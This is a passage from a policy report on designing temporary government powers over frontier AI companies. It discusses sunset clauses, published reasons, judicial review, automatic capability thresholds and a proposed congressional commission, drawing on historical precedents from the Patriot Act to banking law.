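The interruption of access has at least made the weakness public. On 19 October, eight days after news that access had returned, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The details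 still depend on consultation and further regulations. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access or halt a model. The British stopgap now looks more like a step towards legislation than a substitute for it, though Parliament has not yet finished legislating.

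Ministers moved the institute's work to the Cabinet Office in 2026 as part of a wider reorganisation, according to the UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The move brings it closer to the prime minister, but the Institute for Government warns that shifting responsibilities again, just after the science department had settled down, will create uncertainty and reduce focus.

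### Sunset clauses

Governments can also design a stopgap to be easier to replace. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, is the most direct protection against a power outliving its purpose, but its record is mixed. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 of its provisions to expire in 2005, but Congress then made 14 of them permanent.

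Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, one of two provisions in the Act that kept an expiry date, shows how a sunset clause can work. The government used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, a practice that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013. Supporters needed new votes to renew the provision in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years as planned. A deadline seems to work when the public knows how officials have used a power or when the emergency has plainly ended, and AI may meet neither condition.

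It also matters who can renew the power. The president can extend a national emergency alone each year, and in 2025 presidents were still extending one declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. An AI power should lapse unless Congress votes to renew it.

### Published reasons and judicial review

Published reasons guard against favouritism and retaliation because outsiders can check them. In 2018, for example, the Commerce Department decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said the answers would help enforce voting rights. In 2019 the Supreme Court found this explanation "contrived", and the administration dropped the question. If the department had been free to give no reason, its opponents would have had much less to attack. Officials could protect sensitive details about an AI model by showing them only to a judge and a few members of Congress, and publishing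 the rest.

Judicial review lets courts use those reasons to limit power, but they do not always do so in time, or at all. Courts stopped the steel seizure of 1952 in 55 days and the first Pentagon designation of Anthropic in 23 days. They approved the removal of Japanese Americans, and they never ruled on the June directive because the department lifted it first. Congress could require a hearing within, say, 14 days, and let a company continue its case after officials withdraw the order.

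### Thresholds that trigger stronger powers

A weak institution often waits too long to act, but a rule that takes effect automatically can prevent this. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules. Congress added one to American banking law in 1991 because regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open in the 1980s. The less capital a bank has, the more its regulator must restrict it. If the bank's capital falls below 2% of its assets, the regulator normally has to close it within 90 days.

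The rule has limited regulators' ability to ignore troubled banks, but it often takes effect too late. GAO concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital usually falls only after other things have gone wrong. Silicon Valley Bank officially had plenty of capital when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023.

An AI threshold would have to leave time to act. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six months and grows 32-fold in 18. Officials who need six months to put a safeguard in place should therefore set the trigger at about a third of the level they consider dangerous. If they need 18 months, the trigger would be so low that the safeguard might as well apply now.

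### A commission to design the successor

Officials who are busy running a stopgap have little time to design its replacement, and may not want one. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, proposes giving the task to somebody else. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would make its first report within six months and answer four questions:

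- What can the federal government already do about AI, and what must it urgently build?
- What should the law require of developers and of the companies that use their models, and who should enforce it?
- How should information about risks move between developers, agencies and allies?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies straight away, without waiting for the answers.

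Baird's best precedent is the 9/11 Commission, which reported in July 2004. Congress passed a law reorganising the intelligence agencies that December. A private task force convened by the foundation she then led had already spent its first six months in 2002 working out how agencies could share information. Commissions that did not follow a disaster have done much worse. The political scientist Amy Zegart examined 12 studies of American intelligence from the decade before the attacks and found that the government had fully carried out only 35 of their 340 recommendations.

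A commission could also become an excuse for delay. If Congress created one in January 2027, its first report would arrive in July, and a frontier AI bill might already have passed or failed by then. Congress could act without waiting for the report by granting a narrow emergency power in March 2027 that expired two years later, and asking the commission to report by September. Congress would then have 18 months to write a permanent law before the emergency power expired.
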